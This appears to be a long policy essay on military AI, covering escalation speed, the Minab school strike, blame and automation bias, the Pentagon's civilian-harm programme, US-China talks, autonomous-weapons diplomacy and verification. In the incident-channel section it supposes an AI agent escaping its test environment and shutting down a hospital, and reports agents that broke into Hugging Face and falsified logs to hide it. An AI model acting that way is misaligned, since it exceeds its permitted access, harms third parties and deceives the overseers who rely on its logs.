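Recent wars suggest that fast attacks don't necessarily make political decisions fast. In Ukraine, drones can find and hit a vehicle within minutes, yet the front has hardly moved for long periods. Maven helped American forces strike quickly on the first day of the war with Iran, but people had decided to start that war. The known harm from that speed was a greater risk of hitting the wrong places, as at Minab, rather than a loss of control over the war as a whole.

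India and Pakistan provide a closer test because both have nuclear weapons. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan tracked it and did not fire back. In May 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, India took two weeks to begin its strikes. The two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days and stopped after their directors of military operations spoke by telephone. Both episodes ended without a wider war partly because officers had time to think or talk. An automatic response to the missile in 2022 might have started one.

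Kempkey and colleagues give a similar explanation for why smaller conflicts never drew the superpowers into a direct war during the Cold War. They credit direct communication and having hours to make decisions, among other things, and worry that AI will shorten that time. They judge it only "somewhat likely" that this kind of escalation will make a great-power war more probable. That caution seems right, because leaders can still reserve hours for their own decisions even if their ships must respond within seconds.

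### Why automation might make crises safer

Better information could prevent some wars. American satellites, for example, helped end the false fear of a "missile gap". AI that searches satellite images more quickly might likewise show that a rival's exercise is not an invasion. But the same software could help find the rival's missile launchers, which would make them easier to attack and give the rival a reason to use them early.

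People also make terrible decisions under pressure. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. A reliable automated system might have recognised the airliner. When there are only ten seconds to decide, keeping a person in charge may add little safety, and a machine that has passed realistic tests is the better remedy.

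Losing a machine may also be easier to tolerate than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory attack, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off might have been much harder if a pilot had died. But governments send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, so there may be more incidents even if each is less dangerous.

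Arms races don't reliably end in war. The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union didn't, although the naval race between Britain and Germany preceded one. In a 1979 study of 99 serious disputes between major powers, Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Wallace's evidence is weaker than it looks because he counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl corrected for this and made other changes in 1983. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars began without one. States also arm because they expect to fight, so even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that build-ups cause wars.

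Diehl's results are a good reason not to assume that competition over AI will end in war. They are weaker evidence about the effects of speed, because he and Wallace measured military spending, not how long leaders had to make decisions. Competition in AI could make some crises harder to stop without changing how many occur.

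## Does attention to AI let people escape responsibility?

If two automated navies started fighting by accident, both governments could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it. Baker thinks that talk of "AI error" gives officials a similar excuse even when people made the decisions, as they did at Minab. His argument is persuasive partly because it combines a claim that is often true with others that are much harder to prove.

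### Three claims about displaced attention

The accountability objection contains three claims:

1. Talk about AI misdescribes who acted.
2. It reduces the pressure on those people to answer for what they did.
3. It leads to worse policy.

Testing whether a description is wrong requires a record of who decided what. The claim about pressure is harder to test, because nobody can observe how hard Congress and the press would have pushed if no one had mentioned AI. The next best evidence is what they did ask, whether officials used AI as an excuse, and what followed similar strikes that nobody blamed on AI. Supporting the claim about policy requires an example of a decision that went wrong because people were thinking about software, such as buying a better algorithm when the military needed more analysts.

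The claim about description is partly right in the case of Minab, because no evidence has emerged that Claude picked the school. But The Straits Times reports that investigators found over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, so an accurate description has to include both the software and the people who trusted it.

### What Congress asked after the strike

Baker gives Congress writing to Hegseth about the use of AI in the war as one example of misplaced attention, but the House letter of 12 March gives him little support. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026), with more than 100 other Democrats, first asked whether American forces had hit the school, what the target was and why they had attacked it. They then asked whether the Pentagon would investigate a possible war crime. AI was the third of ten items. Other items covered how many people worked on preventing civilian harm and whether Iranians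 could report deaths in Persian or Kurdish.

The ten items contain 20 separate questions. Four are about AI, and two of those concern whether a human checked the software's work. The only AI system Jacobs and colleagues named was Maven, although Baker wrote that nobody was arguing about Maven.

Press coverage fits his complaint better. In one sentence about a letter from more than 120 Democrats, Albergotti mentioned AI first and the possible war crime second. Readers who saw only such summaries could easily have thought Congress was mainly worried about AI.

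Congress then paid less attention to AI. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." ProPublica reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats later sent Hegseth 20 questions about the military's programme for protecting civilians, including its staff and funding.

Members of Congress also asked who had authorised the war, a question Baker thought the debate about Claude had displaced. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing the administration to withdraw American forces from the fighting. The administration replied that hostilities had already ended.

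In November Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. The first, in Massie's *Impeaching Peter Brian Hegseth, Secretary of Defense, for high crimes and misdemeanors*, accuses him of executing "an unlawful order to commence hostilities". Another blames him for the deaths at the school. According to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*, it cites his cuts to civilian-protection staff, his dismissal of the military's top lawyers and his remarks about "stupid rules of engagement". CBS's summary of the charges doesn't mention AI.

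So attention to AI did not replace the questions about law and command. The pressure still achieved little. House Republicans blocked the impeachment, as CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* reports, and the Pentagon kept its investigation secret. Party loyalty and secrecy are a simpler explanation for this than public distraction by AI.

Will Bunch, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain*, called the debate about AI important but "something of a red herring". He thought the Pentagon and the White House would prefer the public to blame a computer program. He may be right, but no senior official has publicly blamed one. Admiral Cooper instead said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). His assurance is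 little help to anyone seeking accountability because it doesn't identify which humans chose this target.

Officials also escaped punishment before anyone could blame AI. After the 2015 attack on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks and apologised, but punished nobody. The response to Minab is worse in that the United States has still not formally admitted anything. But its excuse is that the investigation is unfinished, which it could say after any strike, with or without AI.

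### How people assign blame when a machine is involved

Experiments support the claim about pressure better than the record in Congress does. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl let people delegate a decision that could harm others to a machine or to another person. Decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated to the machine. This is close to what Baker fears, though the harm in a laboratory is trivial compared with a missile strike, and real officials face investigators and journalists.

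Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) suggest a reason in *AI in the Sky*. They asked people about a missile strike that would hit a terrorist compound but might kill a child, and varied whether a human pilot, a drone or another AI system made the decision. More than 80 per cent of the people who were willing to judge the machines said that the attacker, human or machine, should launch the missile. But they assigned blame differently. They saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which could justify what he did, but were less likely to see a machine that way. If the same is true outside the experiment, people who hear that "the AI" chose a target may forget to ask who gave the orders.

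In other cases, people blame the person operating a machine more than the machine. Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a computer controlled together. When only one made an error, people mostly blamed that one, but they blamed the computer less when both did. The researchers worried that the public would therefore underreact to faults in automated cars.

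These results are compatible because the people in them relate to the machine differently. In the first experiment, someone hands over a decision, like a leader who orders the use of an automated system. A driver who shares control is more like the officer at the screen. AI could therefore shield the leader from blame while exposing the officer to it, but none of these studies examined both people in the same military accident.

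### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, there might be nobody to hold responsible. He thought fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

If the designers warned the military that the machine could choose the wrong target, the military accepted the risk. If the machine makes its own choices, blaming its designers is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the machine's choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such a weapon.

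The usual reply is that commanders still have to answer for choosing the system. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) makes a version of this argument, that militaries can divide responsibility among the officers and civilian leaders who decide how to use a weapon. A commander who orders an artillery barrage can't predict where each shell will land, but he knows that some will miss and has to answer for firing near houses. Similarly, a commander who uses a drone that misidentifies one vehicle in 50 has to answer for sending it down a crowded road.

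Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it became less fair as weapons became more autonomous. Gunners understand how shells miss, but a machine that has learned from data might fail in a way that no test revealed. He is right that blaming the commander could then be unfair. But accountability also includes a duty to explain, and commanders can owe an explanation for accidents that aren't their fault. They can say what they knew about the weapon, who had certified it and why they thought it was suitable. If somebody waived a test that would have found the fault, that person is answerable too.

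The reply therefore covers nearly all present systems. Sparrow was writing about machines whose choices nobody could foresee, whereas the error at Minab was an old database entry that people could have corrected. A gap in responsibility may remain when everyone has acted reasonably and the machine still fails. War already produces accidents like that, so Sparrow needs a further argument for why machines make them intolerable.

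Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. These operators absorb the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a mostly competent machine for hours and reacting within seconds.

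The same could happen over Minab. If the Pentagon reprimands only the Central Command staff who relied too much on Maven, they will take blame that also belongs to the people who set the pace and decided who would review the targets. Palantir is unlikely to pay much, because military contractors have protection against product liability, as Crootof points out. But the officials who described the Pentagon's investigation didn't blame only the staff who used Maven.

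People can also escape responsibility when no machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which many officials contribute to a decision and each can blame the others. The small failures that accumulated at Minab are a good example. One solution is to ask who had the power to change how the parts of the process worked together, which is usually someone senior.

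### How human approval becomes a formality

Crootof blames automation bias for the USS *Vincennes*'s attack on an Iranian airliner, which the ship's software had mislabelled as a fighter. The airliner took off on 3 July 1988 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew fired their missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

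The Navy's investigation, however, found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian signal. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending and transmitting a military signal. The investigators attributed these errors to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. A crew that had trusted all of the machine's data would probably not have shot down the airliner, so automation bias explains at most part of what happened.

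The display made the mistake easier because it gave the aircraft's altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them during a battle. The designers had supplied information that could have saved 290 people, but frightened people could easily misread it in that form. The Navy did not punish anyone on the ship.

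Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some participants received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An introductory course might therefore make officers more confident in the software without making them better at noticing its errors.

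The participants' choices also depended on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly tested. The way the military describes a system therefore influences how much officers defer to it, even if the software stays the same. Horowitz and Kahn's participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see a ranked recommendation first and could be even more likely to go along with the machine, though this experiment didn't test that. The participants were members of the public making harmless choices, so the results can't show how often trained officers make the same mistake.

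The design of a targeting process can make human approval a weaker safeguard. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. An officer who checks every target and catches four out of five errors lets four wrong targets through. If the schedule leaves time to check only one target in ten, the same officer lets through about 18. Cooper's assurance would be true in both cases, because a human has approved every strike. The person who wrote the schedule is responsible for most of the difference, but is much harder to identify than the officer who approved the strikes.

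Chatham House makes a related distinction between what an AI system can do and the rules for how people use it. Questions about AI help investigators when they lead to those rules. Asking what Maven checks leads to asking who told the staff what it checks and who decided how much time they would have, whereas asking whether Claude has a personality doesn't lead to anyone in the chain of command.

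### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had recently built an organisation to prevent mistakes like Minab. In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It hired about 166 people, according to Crootof. Some were to work inside targeting teams, where they could point out a school or a family that other staff had missed. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with 40 civilian staff, trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies, according to The Intercept (2026).

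The case for the programme was partly military. Misidentification had caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and a missile that hits the wrong building doesn't hit the enemy. Crootof also reports that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that a military has to choose between protecting civilians and succeeding in its missions. It doesn't prove that protecting civilians made the missions succeed, because better intelligence could have caused both changes.

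The programme had problems before Hegseth took office. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), 15 parts of the department reported trouble finding qualified staff, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the others.

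That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but the department acted as if he had. Offices stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, due to open in October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the staff left or moved to other work. An official at one command told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

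Responsibility for the programme's decline is hard to trace because nobody had to sign an order to end it, even though no AI was involved. But Hegseth could have ended the uncertainty at any time. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be complying with a policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to fix this. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan.

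Some critics think the inspector general was too gentle. A former head of harm assessments at the Center called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept, and Just Security has questioned the office's political independence. But an office suspected of favouring the administration has little reason to exaggerate the administration's failures, so the critical findings are probably sound.

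Cuts of roughly 90 per cent had left fewer than 20 people in the civilian-harm teams by the time of the strike on Minab. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials had also chosen not to involve the group in planning the operation. That choice is harder to excuse than the lack of staff, because even one person could have looked at some of the targets.

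A full team might not have saved the school. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, and the officials investigating the strike don't know whether a review would have raised questions about this one. But the reviewers' work included mapping the civilians around a target, and the school was on Google Maps. The absence of these reviewers is a better explanation than "AI error" because it identifies a safeguard, who removed it and how it might have caught the mistake.

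The programme's history is also the best place to look for evidence that attention to AI has made policy worse. Palantir added an intelligence-checking function to Maven after the strike, while the Pentagon's policy chief rejected a plan to restore compliance with the law on civilian harm. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had also brought in AI assessments while cutting civilian-protection staff. This looks like what Baker feared, a technical remedy in place of an institutional one. But the cuts began a year before anyone asked whether Claude had chosen the school, so that debate can't have caused them. Confidence in AI might have made the cuts easier to accept, but nobody has shown this.

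The two remedies may be compatible. The 2022 plan called for the military to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians. Senator Mark Kelly, who introduced two bills on military AI in June, also signed Warren's letter about the civilian-harm programme.

### Rivalry as an explanation and as an excuse

Competition with China and Russia had made speed a goal long before Hegseth. The Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, announced in 2014, was a bet that technology could make up for a weakness the United States couldn't fix directly. The first two offsets had countered the larger Soviet army, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had their own precision weapons and systems to keep American forces at a distance.

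According to Artificial Bureaucracy, Robert Work insisted that deciding faster than adversaries depended on how the military organised itself, not on any particular technology. In April 2017 he signed the memorandum that created Project Maven. If faster decisions were a matter of organisation, then people could also choose how much checking went into them.

Rivalry would excuse the Pentagon's choices only if the people involved couldn't reasonably have acted otherwise. A ship's captain with 30 seconds to stop an incoming missile may have such an excuse for trusting an automatic defence. The planners of the attack on Iran don't have one for the strike on the school in Minab. The school was a fixed building that had been on a target list for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That was a reason to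 launch a large first attack, but not to leave old targets unchecked in the years before it.

Competition with China doesn't explain the cuts to the civilian-harm programme very well either. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the Pentagon had scrapped it because it didn't fit Hegseth's doctrine of "lethality". The savings were also too small to matter in a race. Even if each of the 166 posts had cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $33 million, or 0.003 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. Staff could also have done much of this work before the war, which would weaken any reply from Hegseth that reviews take too much time.

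The programme's history is good evidence that the Pentagon still had some choice under the pressure of competition. China was America's main rival both in 2022, when Lloyd Austin's Pentagon launched the programme, and in 2025, when Hegseth's Pentagon let it collapse, so the rivalry alone can't explain the two opposite decisions.

The geopolitical view and the accountability objection are therefore compatible. Rivalry helps explain why the Pentagon under both Obama and Trump pursued faster targeting, and dismissing one official would leave the next under the same pressure. Officials under that pressure can still be answerable for the safeguards they keep or remove, which is the point of the objection. The two views conflict only when an official treats the race as a complete excuse, as Hegseth came close to doing in his January strategy.

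## What agreements between states and rules within them can do

Some military AI risks can be reduced by domestic rules alone. The Pentagon could have kept its civilian-harm teams whatever China did, and rules on testing and review can get outdated entries in a targeting database corrected. But American rules can't control how China uses its drones, and they won't stop generals from fearing that they will lose a war. An agreement with a rival won't correct a targeting database, but it can ease the competition over speed or help two governments recognise an accident before one of them retaliates.

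### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest and narrowest agreement came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The South China Morning Post calls this an "understanding", which is about right, since neither leader signed a treaty or accepted inspections. Russia wasn't involved. Any country that could still retaliate hours after an attack gives up little by making this promise. The promise also leaves both sides free to let AI produce the warning on which a president acts.

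In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The White House gave no date for opening the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Two months later, officials still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

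Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By late November there was no public sign of a separate session of the dialogue, although Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen.

That meeting produced several announcements but little text. Bessent described an agreement on military AI, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general call for human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, also without details, according to KJZZ's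 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier he had told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. The two positions are compatible because a deal between the United States and China gives other countries no say.

Bessent described the military agreement in two ways, one narrower than the other. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would forbid the automatic modes of the Patriot and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which neither country is likely to give up. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The war with Iran met that standard, since Trump ordered it, and so did the strike on the school in Minab. Two automated patrols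 that opened fire on each other wouldn't obviously break the rule either, because nobody would have launched a major operation. The narrower version rules out a computer starting a war on its own, which neither government is known to want.

### Whether an incident channel would help

If an AI agent from an American company escaped its test environment and shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt American warning could settle the question. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the planned US-China channel to deal with incidents of roughly this kind, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks anything involving nuclear command should go straight to the two leaders.

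A warning from one government to another has to start with the company where the incident happens. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for when to tell each other. Even an honest company might not know about an incident it should report. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

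Sceptics have good evidence that China may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees some use in talks because they could help both governments understand the risks.

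A government whose hotline call goes unanswered is no worse off than one without a hotline, and a call between Indian and Pakistani officers in 2025 helped end four days of fighting. But the channel officials have described is for accidents with advanced AI models. If a drone struck the wrong side of a border, the two governments would probably need a line between their militaries, whose officers know where their own drones are.

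### The votes and the conference in Geneva

Most states want rules on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against it and 15 states abstaining. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These resolutions are not binding, so a state can vote for one without giving anything up.

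States that want binding rules have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before the conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument.

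About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has some of the most experience with these weapons, supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Several formal meetings were also cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

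After overnight talks that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. All 128 states have therefore committed to further work but have not agreed to limit any weapon. The way to a binding instrument is "still open", as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said, but any state can block the result in 2028, including those that blocked a binding instrument this time.

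Opponents of a ban have a reasonable case. The laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish civilians from soldiers, whether a person or a machine carries them out. A badly drafted ban could also cover defensive systems that make fewer mistakes than a frightened crew. Supporters reply that existing law is too open to dispute when applied to machines. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its proposal would probably still allow systems that shoot down missiles, so the objection about defensive systems is weaker against it than against a general ban.

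Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom. States have done this before, for the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither treaty needed the consent of the United States, Russia or China, and none of the three joined. Both treaties made the weapons harder to justify publicly and reduced the trade in them. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can restrain many countries, though perhaps not the ones that expect to fight those powers.

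### The summit on responsible military AI

A looser process has done little better. Since 2023 a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain" has asked governments to endorse voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the document from the 2024 meeting in Seoul. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

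The principles include human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and the sharing of information about national oversight. Signing would not have created a legal duty. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. That explains why a government might refuse limits that would put it at a military disadvantage, but it explains the American refusal at A Coruña less well, because the Pentagon already had its own rules on human judgment and testing. The American government may just have disliked other countries setting standards for its forces.

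### China's policy beside its weapons

China's stated policy is more restrained than Hegseth's. According to an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, China's 2021 position paper to the weapons convention said that countries should not pursue absolute military advantage, that people should keep meaningful control over AI systems, and that the use of these systems should comply with the laws of war. In 2023 China urged all countries to be prudent in developing and using military AI.

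The Global Times article does not mention China's own programmes. The PLA has pursued AI for targeting, drone swarms and cyberattacks. It has also displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame.

China can build all of this without openly contradicting itself because it defines the forbidden weapons narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the weapons convention divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable, and the definition covers only weapons that hardly any military would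 want.

The American record has a similar gap between words and programmes, but outsiders can see more of it. The United States publishes its rule on autonomous weapons, whereas China publishes no comparable rule for the PLA, and American auditors, courts and newspapers have exposed some of their country's failures. The Global Times article is right that Hegseth's January strategy weakened earlier commitments to responsible AI. That criticism is possible because the strategy is public, and an American making a similar criticism of China would have much less published material to use.

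### Why inspecting software is so hard

An arms control agreement usually needs something to inspect. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Trained people on both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Nobody can yet examine an AI model in this way and prove to a sceptical expert what it will do.

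A treaty might allow drones to find targets but require a person to approve each attack. An inspector could confirm that every drone at a base has the approved program and take a digital fingerprint of the code, which would later show whether anyone had altered that copy. But the next day an engineer could install a different program, perhaps by changing a single setting. To detect this, the inspector's government would need tamper-proof equipment on each drone that constantly reports what the drone is running. That equipment could also reveal to a rival how many drones are ready to fight.

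The approved program might itself have several uses. Software that recognises tanks can count them for an intelligence analyst or aim a weapon at them. A language model that summarises documents at headquarters can also draft a plan of attack. Banning the model would end its harmless uses too, but allowing only those uses would require inspectors to monitor what people do with it every day.

Inspectors could more easily monitor the largest AI models, because training them takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also depends on states being able to see what their rivals are building. Inspecting data centres would help states control the development of superintelligence, but it would not help much with drones, whose programs run on cheap hardware.

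Good verification wouldn't guarantee that an agreement lasts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, even though both countries had decades of experience checking such limits.

### Measures that need little inspection

Some agreements work without inspectors because each side can see the other's violations. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, including not simulating attacks on each other, and a captain could tell whether the other ship was obeying. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a version for autonomous vehicles. It might set minimum distances, which a captain could check, or require a drone to signal when it is operating on its own, though a captain would have to trust that the signal was accurate.

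Shared testing standards need even less trust. If American engineers learn a better way to find faults in a target-recognition program, their own weapons become more reliable even if Chinese engineers don't adopt it. But test results can be as useful to an enemy as to an ally. An army that knows which weather confuses its opponent's drones, for example, will attack in that weather. Governments can probably share testing methods while keeping the results secret.

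A ban on a particular use can also last without inspection if states gain little by breaking it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but militaries can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. States accepted the ban partly because an army can win without blinding anyone. They likewise give up little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launch.

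These agreements are generally easiest to reach where competition matters least. Militaries will promise not to automate the launch of nuclear weapons, but they are much less willing to slow the drones that might decide a battle. Such measures therefore won't stop the competition, but they can reduce accidents, which harm both rivals and give neither an advantage. The Kroc Institute recommends this kind of voluntary or two-country step while the main powers refuse a treaty.

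### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires the weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review some kinds before development and again before fielding.

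The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean approving every shot on a drone patrol but only switching on a missile defence system. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the rule hard for outsiders to enforce. The directive also covers weapons and not systems like Maven, which only recommend targets, so full compliance would not have protected the children in Minab.

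The directive appears to be still in force, but nothing guarantees that it will remain so. The deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews when the military need is urgent, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive the directive itself. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but that requirement doesn't give Congress the power to stop them. In June Trump ordered the security agencies to adopt AI faster and also to keep it controllable, with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump or a later president could withdraw that order too.

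### What Congress could put into law

A statute would be harder to remove. In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, urged Congress to include guardrails on military AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Congress often finishes the act in December, so an appeal as late as October suggests the guardrails were far from certain. If Congress leaves the guardrails out, Democrats could try again after they take control in January, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

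Some people oppose such laws even though they share their aim. Horowitz and Kahn's work on definitions shows why: a law that defined "autonomous" carelessly might forbid a missile defence system from the 1980s but fail to cover a drone that needs only a quick human confirmation. Technology also changes faster than Congress legislates. A law could avoid most of these problems by requiring procedures instead of banning machines. It could make the directive's reviews compulsory, extend them to software that recommends targets, and require officials to record who approved each waiver and why.

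The civilian-harm programme declined even though federal law required a policy on protecting civilians, which is a reason not to expect too much from legislation. A new law would need funding and a Congress willing to check whether it was being carried out.

Independent testing is the most useful place to spend the money. The saving Hegseth expected from halving the operational testing office is about 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion budget, so the expense can't be the main objection. Supporters of speed argue more convincingly that testers have a reason to keep testing, because they get blamed when they miss a fault but rarely when a useful weapon arrives late. Congress could address this by setting deadlines based on the danger, perhaps an afternoon for a chatbot and weeks for a drone's targeting program. The testers would also have to report failures directly to Congress.

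### Paying for accidents in war

Crootof's proposal deals with harm that testing fails to prevent. In *War Torts* (2022), she argues that states should pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. Ordinary law works this way in many areas; a company whose truck injures someone, for example, may have to pay even if the driver committed no crime. In war, however, a state owes reparations only for unlawful acts.

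Victims would have to show only that the attack caused the harm, not what an officer intended or how a neural network reached its answer. The scheme suits AI well because militaries keep the evidence about intentions and software secret. It would also give governments a financial reason to prevent mistakes. If a government owed $1 million for each civilian it killed, a reviewer who cost $200,000 a year would pay for herself by preventing one death every five years.

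Condolence payments to civilians harmed by American operations are currently voluntary. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them, but the Pentagon has often spent very little of it. A full year's fund would come to about $19,000 for each of the 156 people killed at Minab.

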